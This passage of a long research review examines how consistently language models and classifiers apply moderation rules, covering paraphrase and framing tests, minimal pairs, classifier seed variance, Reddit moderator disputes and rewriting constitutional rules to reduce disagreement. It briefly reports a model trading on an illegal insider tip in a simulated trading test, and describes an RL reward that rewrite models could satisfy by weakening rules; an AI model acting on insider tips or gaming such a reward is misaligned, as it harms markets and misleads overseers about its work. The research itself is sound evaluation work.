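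Some of those changes may be legitimate. One original question asks whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students." One of its paraphrases is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who supports grants for poorer students but not free tuition could reasonably answer no to the original and yes to the paraphrase. Only one person checked the paraphrases, so we can't tell how often a second person would have objected. Alhetelah and Ahmad also didn't measure how much the models' answers vary when the same question is asked again. None of the five models is current.

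Newer models appear steadier, but the evidence is limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged every scenario three times in "instant" mode, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and three times in "thinking" mode. Ten of the base scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of these ten pairs in each mode. Across the five models, the verdict changed with the wording on 2 of 50 pairs in instant mode and 4 of 50 in thinking mode.

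Madur concludes that these models are highly robust to paraphrasing, but ten pairs are too few to establish that for any one model. The paper's own confidence intervals extend about 20 points in each direction, and a model whose verdict changed on a quarter of all pairs would still match on at least nine out of ten about 24 percent of the time. The results also can't show whether thinking helps or hurts. Identical prompts produced different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, so rerun noise alone could explain the handful of changes.

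Both studies tested models' opinions without giving the models a written rule to apply. A rule gives a model a fixed standard, so its verdicts may be more consistent than its opinions, but neither study can show whether they are.

### Asking the opposite question

A tester can also leave the facts alone and reverse the question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he knows a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with four proposals:

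- "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store."
- "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store."

Agreeing with a positive proposal or disagreeing with a negative one counts as endorsing the robbery. Each model answered every proposal 30 times, and the researchers calculated

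fragility index = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

across the four proposals. The mean was 0.52 over 23 models. It was 0.36 for both the American and the Chinese commercial models and 0.81 for small open models.

The small open models disagreed with 71 percent of the proposals that said "should" and 80 percent of those that said "should not," so they mostly answered "disagree" whatever the proposal said. If disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action, they endorsed it in 29 percent of answers to "should" and 80 percent of answers to "should not." Elkins and Chun describe this as endorsing robbery despite the explicit "not." Some of the models in Hu's benchmark similarly favored an answer letter. A model that always answers "disagree" would get the worst possible index, 1.0, without endorsing anything.

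The proposals also aren't logically equivalent, although the paper claims they are. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reject both "should" and "should not," and the proposals about saving the daughter differ by more than the word "not." Elkins and Chun concede both points in a companion paper, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), although they found that only one of 198 responses took the middle position.

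In the companion paper, two annotators read those 198 responses, including the models' written reasoning. The simple scoring had counted 102 of them as endorsements, but 39 of those (38 percent) were not, mostly because the reasoning opposed the action. Under the negative proposals, genuine endorsement was between 32 and 36 percent for all three groups of models. Most of the small models' apparent endorsement of actions such as robbery was therefore a scoring error. In 13 percent of the responses, the reasoning contradicted the decision, perhaps because the output format made models state the decision first.

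The figures also differ between the two papers, so anyone quoting them should name the paper they come from. The companion paper covers 16 models and about 27,000 decisions. The paper on 23 models reports 39,975 decisions, but that total includes three models the researchers later excluded, and 23 models could have produced at most 38,640. Gemini 3 Flash has a perfect index of 0.00 in one paper and 0.18 in the other.

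The method works better for policy verdicts than for dilemmas. "Does this post break the rule?" and "Does this post comply with the rule?" leave no middle position when the rule settles the case, so a coherent model answers yes to exactly one of them. The companion paper's signed measure carries over easily:

lean toward yes = share of yes to "break" + share of yes to "comply" − 1

If a model answers yes for 40 percent of posts when asked whether they break a rule, and yes for 75 percent when asked whether they comply, the two figures add up to 115 percent instead of 100, so the model leans toward yes by 15 points. The tester should still compare the two answers for each post, because opposite errors on different posts can cancel out in the totals.

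### Facts that should not matter

Some edits change a fact that should not affect the verdict. Madur's scenarios include ten triplets. The three scenarios in each triplet tell the same story about people who differ in a characteristic such as nationality, race, gender or religion. In instant mode, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave mixed verdicts on three of the ten triplets, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 on two each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on one each. In thinking mode, every model gave mixed verdicts on one triplet.

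Those numbers are hard to compare with the results for paraphrases, because three verdicts have more chances to differ than two. If a model removes a post with probability *p*, three independent verdicts are mixed with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 times the probability for two. The drop from three triplets to one may also be due to chance. Madur notes that the measure can't show which group got the harsher verdict, which matters a great deal to an operator. A tester can find out by recording the direction of each change.

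Madur's list of characteristics also includes age, occupation and criminal history. Whether these matter depends on the rule. The buyer's age is decisive under a rule about selling alcohol, but age may not matter under a rule about dangerous stunts. The tester has to decide which characteristics matter for each rule and record that decision with the expected verdict.

Names are an easier case. In an experiment that researchers posted on a forum, models played a stock trader who receives an illegal tip. Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip in 43 percent of runs when its employer was "Meridian Partners" and in 88 percent when it was "Phoenix Asset Management." The Claude and GPT models never traded on it. The experiment measured the models' own actions, not their judgments of others, but a company's name is irrelevant to both. Some of the other rewrites changed more than the wording. One turned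 a coming merger into an acquisition to be announced "tomorrow," which makes the tip more specific.

Rewriting a post in another dialect changes both its wording and a fact of the case, since the dialect may suggest who wrote the post. If a model removes a post in African American English and allows its standard English equivalent, the operator has a fairness problem as well as an inconsistency. The annotators in *Say It Another Way* had no formal expertise in the dialect, so a platform that runs this test needs people who speak it.

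### Facts that should matter

The opposite test changes a fact the rule depends on. The harbor post at high tide and at low tide is what linguists call a minimal pair, two items that differ in a single element. The method reached language models through two ideas from 2020: the directional expectation test, part of the CheckList framework in *Beyond Accuracy*, and the contrast set. To make a contrast set, people who know the task edit items from an existing test set by hand, in small ways that usually change the right answer. A model passes a set only if it gets every item right. A model that has learned a shortcut, such as associating one word with one label, can do well on the original items and fail the edited ones.

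To build a pair of cases for a policy, the tester lists the facts the rule depends on and changes one of them. Two people then independently write down the expected verdict and the part of the rule that requires it. If their verdicts differ, the pair belongs with the unclear cases and can't be used to test whether a model changes its decision correctly.

Some edits should change the correct decision from "allow" to "remove," as the change to low tide does, and others should change it from "remove" to "allow." For example, replacing "You should all try it!" with "Never try this!" in the low-tide post means that it no longer encourages anyone. A model might notice every added hazard but overlook facts that make a post acceptable, and a test that only adds hazards would miss that.

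A model can also change its verdict correctly for the wrong reason. Elkins and Chun suspect that models react to words such as "rob" without working out the sentence around them, though their data can't confirm it. A model might remove any post that contains "low tide." A control version can test for this: "Jumped off the 3-meter harbor wall at high tide today. You should all try it! Beach walk at low tide later." The expected verdict is "allow." If the model removes both this post and the one about jumping at low tide, it probably reacted to the phrase.

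### Finding where the verdict switches

A minimal pair compares only two versions of a case. When a rule depends on a quantity, a longer series of versions can show the value at which the model's verdict changes. Suppose the rule is "Remove posts about giving alcohol to anyone under 18," and the post is "Giving my 17-year-old cousin a bottle of wine tonight!" The tester writes versions with the ages 12, 15, 17, 18 and 21. The verdict should switch once, from "remove" at 17 to "allow" at 18.

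The tester then writes the whole series in several equivalent wordings. The table shows verdicts that a model might return.

| Wording, shown with the age 17 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 21 | Where the verdict switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Giving my 17-year-old cousin a bottle of wine tonight!" | remove | remove | remove | allow | allow | Once, in the right place |
| "My cousin (17) is getting a bottle of wine from me tonight!" | remove | remove | remove | remove | allow | Once, too late |
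| "Tonight I'm giving a bottle of wine to my cousin, who is 17!" | remove | remove | allow | allow | allow | Once, too early |
| "A bottle of wine from me to my 17-year-old cousin tonight!" | remove | allow | remove | allow | allow | Three times |

The last three wordings each produce four correct verdicts out of five, but the errors are different. In the second wording, the verdict switches at a different age, which the tester can find by adding the ages 19 and 20. If it switches at 21, the model may be applying the American drinking age instead of the age in the rule text. In the last wording, no single age separates the verdicts, since the model allows a post about wine for a 15-year-old and removes the same post about a 17-year-old.

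Before calling that an error in reasoning, the tester has to rule out rerun noise. Suppose the model's probability of answering "remove" falls with age, as it should, from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. If the tester runs each version only once, the verdict will still go back from "allow" to "remove" at a higher age in about 25 percent of such tests. Running every version several times and comparing the shares of "remove" reduces this noise. The model's line lies where that share crosses one half, and the share should not rise with age.

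A series is useful even when the rule names no number. Under the rule "Remove posts that encourage dangerous stunts," moderators may disagree about whether a 5-meter wall is high enough to count. The tester can still vary the height from 1 to 20 meters in otherwise identical posts and require the verdict to switch only once, at the same height in every wording. The operator can also learn from the switching point how high a wall must be for the model to treat the stunt as dangerous, which a single verdict on the 3-meter wall can't show.

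### Scoring steadiness and correct change together

A tester needs both results from the same cases. For equivalent rewrites, the excess flip rate is the right measure, provided the tester subtracts the average noise of both wordings. For fact-changed variants, a matching measure is the net correct change, the share of pairs whose verdicts change in the expected direction minus the share that change in the opposite direction. If a model removes the original post with probability *p* and the variant with probability *v*, and only the variant should come down, then

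net correct change = (1 − *p*)*v* − *p*(1 − *v*) = *v* − *p*

A model does not raise its score on this measure by favoring one verdict or by varying its verdicts at random. A model that ignores the post has *v* = *p* and scores zero, however often it removes posts.

The table shows both measures for five imaginary models on the harbor family. A model should allow the original and its rewrite and remove the low-tide version. The last column gives the chance that a model gets all three right in a single run, which is the score used with contrast sets.

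| Model | Probability of "remove" (original, rewrite, low tide) | Excess flip rate | Net correct change | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always allows | 0, 0, 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 points | 0 points | 12.5% |
| Mostly overlooks the tide | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 points | 10 points | 16% |
| Notices the tide but reacts to wording | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 25 points | 80 points | 32% |
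| Does both well | 0.02, 0.05, 0.97 | 0.1 points | 95 points | 90% |

The model that reacts to wording has the worst excess flip rate, yet it is the only one of the first four whose decisions depend much on the rule. A plain average of steadiness and correct change would hide this, because a model that always allows would get full marks for steadiness and none for correct change, which averages to half marks.

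The share of families with every verdict right is the easiest figure to explain to an operator, but it falls as families get larger. If a model gets each verdict right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets a family of three entirely right 94 percent of the time. For a family of 25, such as five ages in five wordings, that drops to 60 percent. The figure is therefore comparable only between families of the same size.

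The fact-changed variants need rewording too, because a model may respond to "low tide" but not to "when the tide was out," and a test that rewords only the original post would not detect this. It also helps to report the net correct change separately for each kind of fact, such as ages, hazards and exceptions, since a model could handle every change of age correctly and still miss every change in the tide.

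## Inconsistent moderation verdicts and unclear rules

Moderation verdicts varied for arbitrary reasons before platforms began putting their policies into prompts. Researchers found this variation in trained classifiers, and moderators' logs show that people also reverse one another's decisions. If unclear rules cause most of the inconsistency, verdicts should change mostly on posts that people disagree about, and clearer rules should make those changes less common. The evidence on both points is mixed.

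### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

A platform that trains its own classifier usually starts from a general language model and trains it further on sentences that people have labeled toxic or harmless. A random seed sets the starting values of the model's last layer and the order of the training examples. In January 2024, Gomez and colleagues took the most accurate of the widely downloaded toxicity classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which had been trained on the ToxiGen dataset. To measure how much the seed matters, they repeated the training 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 versions whose errors stayed close to the original's. They did the same with a classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset and kept 16 of 20 versions.

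An operator would have had no reason to prefer one version over another. The ToxiGen versions, for example, were all 83 to 87 percent accurate on that dataset's test sentences. But they often disagreed on individual sentences from four public collections.

| | 35 ToxiGen versions | 16 Jigsaw versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average share of pairs of versions that disagreed | 8.3% | 6.9% |

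Part of the gap between 34.2 and 23.9 percent comes from comparing 35 versions with 16. The pairwise flip rate in the second row avoids this problem. Together, the two rows show that when the ToxiGen versions disagreed on a sentence, about 24 percent of the pairs differed, equivalent to a split of roughly 5 versions against 30. A majority vote among many versions would therefore make most of these verdicts repeatable, but the platform would have to run all of those models.

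The test sentences were harder to classify than everyday posts. Some of the four collections consist mostly of veiled hate speech or sentences that people wrote to fool classifiers. The original ToxiGen classifier was right on only 58 to 68 percent of the sentences in three of the collections and 83 percent in the fourth, ToxiGen itself. Even in ToxiGen, 28.6 percent of the sentences received conflicting verdicts.

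The conflicts were also more common on sentences aimed at some groups than at others. Among the ToxiGen versions, 35 percent of anti-LGBTQ sentences received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30 percent of misogynist or misandrist ones. Among the Jigsaw versions, conflicts were more than twice as common on racist sentences as on misogynist or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues call this discrimination, because some groups get less predictable protection from abuse than others. Their figures can't show whether the target group itself makes verdicts unstable or whether the sentences about some groups are harder to read. The remedy would depend on the cause.

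Gomez and colleagues also tested whether the versions disagreed on the same sentences as people did. In two further collections, several annotators had labeled each sentence, and the researchers counted a sentence as unclear if at least one annotator dissented. The versions disagreed more often on unclear sentences, although their training included no information about which sentences had divided people. The versions also disagreed on many sentences that the annotators had labeled unanimously.

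This definition of "unclear" depends on how many people labeled a sentence, which ranged from 1 to 815 in one collection. A sentence labeled by one person always counts as clear, while a single dissenting vote among hundreds makes a sentence unclear. Some of the "clear" sentences that divided the classifiers may therefore have counted as clear only because too few people labeled them.

### From retrained classifiers to prompted models

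*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used service for moderating comments, as a sign that moderation is moving to generative language models. With these models, the arbitrary choice that can change a verdict is the model, the prompt's wording or its layout, instead of the random seed. Arbitrary verdicts are also easier to detect. Gomez and colleagues had to train 60 models to expose them, while an operator with a policy in a prompt can reword it and compare the results the same day.

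Later work suggests that a single model's verdicts stay fairly consistent when its instructions become more or less detailed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and found that 95 to 96 percent of each model's verdicts stayed the same across levels of detail. The remaining 4 to 5 percent includes any verdicts that would have changed on a rerun with the same instructions.

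Different models also usually gave the same verdict, and when they didn't, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. The correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 cited each rule was 0.87 on posts where their verdicts matched and 0.48 where they differed. If the cited rules drove the verdicts, this fits the idea that some disagreements come from different interpretations of the policy. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements, and which verdict they preferred depended on the type of disagreement.

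Changing the model can affect moderation more than changing the instructions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time and its GPT-5 only 1.2 percent. If both models received the same requests, they treated at least 2.7 percent of them differently, and possibly more, since they may have refused different ones. Over time, the same model also changed how it moderated the same topic, without public notice. Because these refusals come from the models' training, nobody outside the company can tell whether a rule changed or only its application.

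### How often Reddit moderators reverse one another

Whether this amount of inconsistency is tolerable depends partly on how consistent people are. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, under its own rules, often with the help of simple bots. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. They left out everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 because language models might have changed how people moderate. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, covering 3.7 million comments.

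A comment counted as disputed if at least two different moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on it. Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven was disputed, but the figure behind this, 13.54 percent, is a share of moderation actions. If it counts disputed actions, as its wording suggests, at most about 8 percent of comments were disputed, because each disputed comment involves at least two actions. If the researchers instead divided the number of disputed comments by the number of actions, the share was about 16 percent.

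The paper is also unclear about how many of these disputes were between people. It reports that 54 percent of disputed cases involved only human moderators, but also that 87 percent of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 8 percent began and ended with humans. The 54 percent and 8 percent figures can't both be true of the same set of cases. Depending on which is right, disputes between people account for between 1 and 7 percent of all actions.

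Many of the disputes involving bots arose because the bot couldn't apply a rule that may have been perfectly clear, not because people interpreted the rule differently. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95 percent of the time, usually because of a keyword. One filter meant to catch racism removed a comment in which a European jokingly called himself a "europoor." Another enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren" and removed a comment that contained the word "entrenched." In 93 percent of the sequences where a human acted right after a bot, the bot had removed the comment and the human restored it.

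Disputes were relatively more common where the verdict depended on the writer's intent. Trolling made up almost 10 percent of disputed cases with a stated reason and 5 percent of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another to disrupt it, were also overrepresented among disputed cases. Rules about formatting, such as minimum length, caused few disputes. In the harbor post, nobody can tell from the text whether "You should all try it!" is a serious invitation or a joke among friends, and rewriting the rule wouldn't change that.

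Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 more days of experience in the role than the colleague they overruled. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experts correct beginners. But 51 days is a small gap over a five-year period, and senior moderators may overrule juniors because they have the standing to do so.

The logs don't provide a human flip rate comparable to a model's. They can show a dispute only if someone looked at a comment again, which is more likely after a complaint or a bot's removal. A comparable baseline would require two moderators to judge the same random sample of comments without seeing each other's verdicts.

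### Language models on disputed comments

Alipour and colleagues then gave 24,000 of these comments to six language models, along with each subreddit's description and rules, and compared the models' verdicts with the moderators' final action. They scored the models with macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals so that a model can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when both verdicts are equally common. The table gives the results for Llama 70B, the best of the six.

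| What happened to the comment | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Only humans acted, and nobody disagreed | 0.61 |
| Moderators disagreed, and at least one was a bot | 0.59 |
| Human moderators disagreed with one another | about 0.51 |
| A bot acted, and nobody disagreed | about 0.51 |

On comments that divided human moderators, the best model did no better than chance. It scored just as low on comments that a bot had handled without dispute, so human disagreement can't be the only reason it failed. A keyword bot's unreviewed removals are partly arbitrary labels that no careful reader of the rules would reproduce.

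Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough. They base this on a measure of how much a comment's text helps a trained language model predict the final action. But moderators can also see the surrounding conversation and the user's history, which the models lacked. The measure shows that the comment alone often isn't enough to decide the case, but not how well a model would do with the information moderators have. The results also concern agreement with a final action, so a model could score 0.51 and still return the same verdict every time.

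### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues tested whether unclear rules cause disagreement and whether better rules reduce it. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and changed each from a rule for choosing between two answers into a requirement for a single answer, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood."

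Five freely downloadable models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then judged whether the chatbot's answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and chatbots, and most had nothing to do with the rules.

The researchers measured disagreement on each conversation with entropy, which for five verdicts is 0.72 bits if one model dissents and 0.97 if the models split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. The worst was the rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment and protection against discrimination." The models disagreed on 94 percent of the conversations under that rule, with an average entropy of 0.81. That average means more than half of the disagreements were three-to-two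 splits.

If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the chatbot supplies one, models may give different verdicts on whether the response "clearly recognize[s]" a right to equality. One may answer no because the response never mentions equality, and another may answer yes because nothing in it denies equality. He and colleagues observe that Constitutional AI has no step that checks whether a rule applies to a conversation.

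Rewriting the principles as requirements probably created some of this ambiguity. Under the original principle, a model comparing two spreadsheet answers would find them equally good on equality, and its choice would hardly matter. Under the rewritten rule, it must decide whether an answer that doesn't mention equality complies. The share of rules with frequent disagreement is therefore a better measure of ambiguity in these 56 requirements than in Anthropic's constitution.

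### Twelve instructions for reading a rule

Judges who disagree about a statute can still agree on a method of reading it. He and colleagues wrote 12 such methods as short instructions, most of them based on principles from *Reading Law*, by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. They chose the five rules the models disagreed on most, had the same models judge 5,000 conversations with no instruction and with each of the 12, and calculated the entropy. The table gives the average entropy over the five rules.

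| Instruction | What the model has to do | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Judge as it sees fit | 0.67 |
| Surplus meaning | Assume that every word adds something | 0.52 |
| Negative implication | Treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out | 0.55 |
| Whole principle | Read the text as one coherent whole | 0.57 |
| Harmonization | Read the parts so that they don't conflict | 0.57 |
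| Consistent usage | Give a repeated term the same meaning each time | 0.58 |
| Ordinary meaning | Use the everyday sense of each word | 0.58 |
| Narrow | Follow the plain words and ignore their purpose | 0.58 |
| Grammar-based | Let sentence structure limit the meaning | 0.59 |
| Broad | Serve the purpose, even against the literal text | 0.59 |
| Specific over general | Let a specific provision override a general one | 0.60 |
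| Omitted case | Don't stretch the text to situations it doesn't cover | 0.60 |
| General terms | Apply general words generally | 0.61 |

Every instruction lowered average entropy, and the rule about equality improved most, from 0.81 to 0.55 under "negative implication." But much of the improvement may have nothing to do with interpretation. The narrow and broad instructions are nearly opposite, yet they reduced entropy by almost the same amount. The "consistent usage" instruction concerns repeated terms, yet it lowered entropy from 0.64 to 0.50 for the rule "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control," which repeats none.

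This pattern could result from how the researchers chose the rules. They picked the five that caused the most disagreement under the plain prompt, so almost any other prompt was likely to cause less. Testing a control instruction of similar length, but without guidance on interpretation, would show how much of the drop comes from the legal content.

Some instructions also made the models disagree on conversations where they had agreed. To measure the net effect, He and colleagues took the average decrease in entropy on conversations where the models had disagreed and subtracted the average increase on those where they had agreed. Most instructions had a positive net effect for the rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," only the "surplus meaning" instruction did, so an operator can't assume that an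 instruction that helps with one rule will help with another.

### Rewriting a rule to reduce disagreement

He and colleagues also tried to repair the rules. To measure disagreement quickly, they had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction. If the 12 verdicts differed, the rule allowed more than one reading.

Which rules count as ambiguous in these experiments depends heavily on the interpreters. None of the five rules with the highest entropy under the 12 instructions, which stand in for a group of interpreters, is among the five that divided the models most. The clearest example is the equality rule, which divided the five models on 94 percent of conversations but was the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen2.5-32B read it under different instructions, with an entropy of at most 0.03.

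The researchers used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the revisions, and they tried two methods.

In the prompting method, the researchers gave the small model a rule and three conversations on which the 12 readings had disagreed, and it wrote ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version with the lowest entropy on a separate set of conversations and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement fell below 0.01.

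**Reinforcement learning.** Here the small model learned from a numerical reward, and training strengthened whatever produced higher-scoring revisions. The reward was

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

where similarity is based on the number of characters changed. In one variant the model practiced on a single rule, and in another it practiced on all five.

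The table shows the five revisions that the paper presents as the best, with their entropy on 5,000 new conversations. All five came from the model that was trained on all the rules. The last column is the average rating from human reviewers, where 1 means the revision mostly kept the meaning and −1 means the meaning changed significantly.

| Original: "Your response must…" | Revision: "Your response must…" | Entropy before | Entropy after | Human rating |
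|---|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty… | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty… | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation… | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation… | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought… | not contain any content that violates the right to freedom of thought… | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
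| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

These are large reductions. The smallest possible disagreement among 12 verdicts is 11 to 1, which has an entropy of 0.41 bits. An average of 0.033 bits therefore means that all 12 verdicts agreed on at least 92 percent of the conversations.

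### Whether the revised rules are weaker

Entropy is zero when all readings agree, whether they find that an answer complies or that it doesn't, so the reward can't distinguish a clear rule from one that nearly every answer passes. In the variant with practice on a single rule, every practice conversation had an entropy of at least 0.9, so a model that left the rule unchanged received a reward of at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. A revision that every answer satisfied would receive 0.92, even if it kept only 60 percent of the original text.

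The similarity term gives little protection because it counts characters and doesn't measure meaning. Inserting "not" before "discourage" would add only four characters but reverse the torture rule.

The first three revisions in the table replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing something. For the torture rule, a conversation that never mentions torture arguably breaks the duty but satisfies the ban, so nearly every ordinary conversation passes the new version under any reading. That would be enough to explain the drop to 0.027.

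The last two revisions could have produced agreement in the opposite way. An answer about spreadsheets doesn't "prioritize actions that reduce global risks," so the model may have judged on every reading that it broke the rule, or it may have passed such answers as harmless. The share of answers that complied before and after each revision would settle this, but the paper's text and tables don't report it.

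Revising a rule can increase agreement just by making nearly every answer fail. In one rejected revision, the prompting method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Almost no chatbot answer contains one, so interpreters of every school would agree that the answers break the rule.

A ban on promoting torture may still be a better rule than a duty to oppose it. The duty could be read as requiring a chatbot to denounce torture during a spreadsheet lesson, and legislators routinely prefer a prohibition that people can follow to a duty that is hard to specify. On that view, the revision removed an unintended reading, and the conversations it newly allows should be allowed. But the revision also allows answers that the original was probably meant to catch. Asked whether a regime was right to torture prisoners,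 a chatbot could reply with a neutral list of the methods used. That answer plausibly satisfies the ban on promoting torture but breaks the duty to oppose it.

Agreement on random conversations reveals little about such answers, because few users ask about torture. A better test would use conversations to which the rule applies, with the expected verdicts written down in advance, and compare the net correct change under both versions of the rule. The revised rule is clearer if it lowers entropy and still separates approval of torture from opposition to it, but mostly weaker if it passes everything except open praise.

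He and colleagues asked seven people whether there was "a substantial shift in meaning" between each original rule and its revisions. The torture rule's revision averaged 0.43, which means that four or five reviewers thought it mostly kept the meaning and one or two thought the meaning had changed significantly. This majority met the researchers' standard. But all seven accepted a different revision, which required answers to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture and kept the duty to act. The researchers chose the revisions with the lowest entropy among those that passed the human check, so the version that every reviewer accepted must have caused more disagreement between readings than the chosen one.

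The reviewers also compared the texts without looking at any cases. Someone comparing "respect everyone's privacy" with "not infringe upon anyone's privacy" may think they mean the same thing. The difference appears only in answers that do neither, as most do. The six-point check that Weng and colleagues used for equivalent rewrites would probably have rejected the torture revision.

He and colleagues recommend human review at the end of the process. Their experiment doesn't show that the revisions make different models agree, because only Qwen2.5-32B judged the revised rules in the published results. The five models had already agreed on 76 percent of conversations under the original torture rule.

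### How much inconsistency falls on unclear cases

Studies that compare models with people suggest that inconsistent verdicts are somewhat more common on unclear cases, but much less so than we would expect if unclear rules were the cause. Gomez and colleagues found that classifiers disagreed more on sentences that divided annotators, but also disagreed a good deal on sentences that didn't. Weng and colleagues found that three of the four small judges they tested had similar excess flip rates on clear and ambiguous cases. The study by He and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the conversations, so it can't show whether the models disagreed about the same ones that people would.

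Most changed verdicts can fall on clear cases even when verdicts on unclear cases are much more likely to change, because clear cases are so much more common. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, of which 900 are clear, meaning that people agree about them, and 100 are unclear. When the operator rewords the policy, a model's verdict changes on 5 percent of the clear posts and 20 percent of the unclear ones. That makes 45 changed verdicts on clear posts and 20 on unclear ones, so 69 percent of the changes are on clear posts.

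A study with equal numbers of clear and unclear cases would give the opposite impression. With 500 of each and the same rates, 80 percent of the changes would fall on unclear cases. Researchers often add unclear cases for good reasons, as Weng and colleagues and Alipour and colleagues did, but an operator has to apply the rates to the platform's own mix of posts before deciding what to fix. If the rates in the example were right, even a perfectly clear rule would prevent at most 20 of the 65 changed verdicts. Preventing the other 45 would take a better model, a different prompt or several runs per post.

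## Whether example decisions make verdicts more consistent

An operator can change a prompt without revising its rule by adding example decisions, which are sample cases with their verdicts and sometimes the reasons for them. For instance, they can keep the rule "Remove posts that encourage dangerous stunts" and list examples below it. Researchers call this few-shot prompting and call a prompt without examples zero-shot.

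### What examples can add to a rule

Suppose the stunt rule comes with two examples:

- "Backflip off the 2-meter pier at high tide. Your turn!" (allow)
- "Backflip off the 12-meter cliff at high tide. Your turn!" (remove)

The pier example is permitted even though every backflip carries some risk, so "dangerous" can't mean "carrying any real risk". The cliff example shows that "Your turn!" counts as encouragement. Together, the examples place the height threshold between 2 and 12 meters, and the harbor post, at 3 meters, is close to the permitted end. That comparison is the same whether its author wrote "jumped" or "leapt".

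Examples could therefore make verdicts more consistent by making a case less borderline. Suppose the version of the harbor post that doesn't mention the tide has a 45 percent chance of removal under one wording and 55 percent under another. The verdicts under the two wordings then differ about half the time. If the examples lower the log-odds of "remove" by 2 under both wordings, the chances fall to about 10 and 14 percent, and the verdicts differ 21 percent of the time.

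Lawyers make a similar argument for precedent. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models with judges, who start from the text of a statute and turn to earlier rulings to learn what it means. Rulings that apply the law to varied facts gradually settle ambiguities in the text. Precedent also restrains judges, who sometimes have to follow rulings they disagree with.

Caputo also cautions that several rules may fit the earlier rulings equally well, and a judge then chooses between them by considering justice or policy. Models also extend past patterns, and he asks what should happen when several answers are plausible and the one that best fits the pattern isn't the one people want. The two stunt examples fit "remove jumps from above 5 meters", "remove jumps from above 10 meters" and "remove jumps from cliffs". All three rules allow the harbor post, but only the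 5-meter rule removes a jump from an 8-meter bridge. If the wording of the bridge post affects which rule a model infers, the examples have moved the inconsistency to other posts. Using a pier in both examples would eliminate the cliff rule, because the examples would then differ only in height.

People also settle vague rules by discussing cases. To prepare a set of Bluesky posts for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two of the researchers labeled 100 posts separately, discussed their disagreements and wrote down how to decide the borderline ones. They then labeled 1,000 random posts and disagreed on 31. They resolved 21 of those through discussion, which led to further clarifications. The researchers did not test labeling from the definitions alone, so the low number of disagreements may be due more to how few random posts are borderline than to the earlier discussion.

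### When past decisions bind the judge

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, replaced the rule with past cases. For each new case, their software finds the 15 most similar past cases by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The verdicts on the chosen precedents determine the new verdict, even if the person or model would have decided otherwise.

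The researchers compared this method with written guidelines on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, either as people who had been targets of toxic content would rate them or as people who had only seen such content would. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the guidelines, in percentage points, where accuracy means agreement with the group's recorded decisions.

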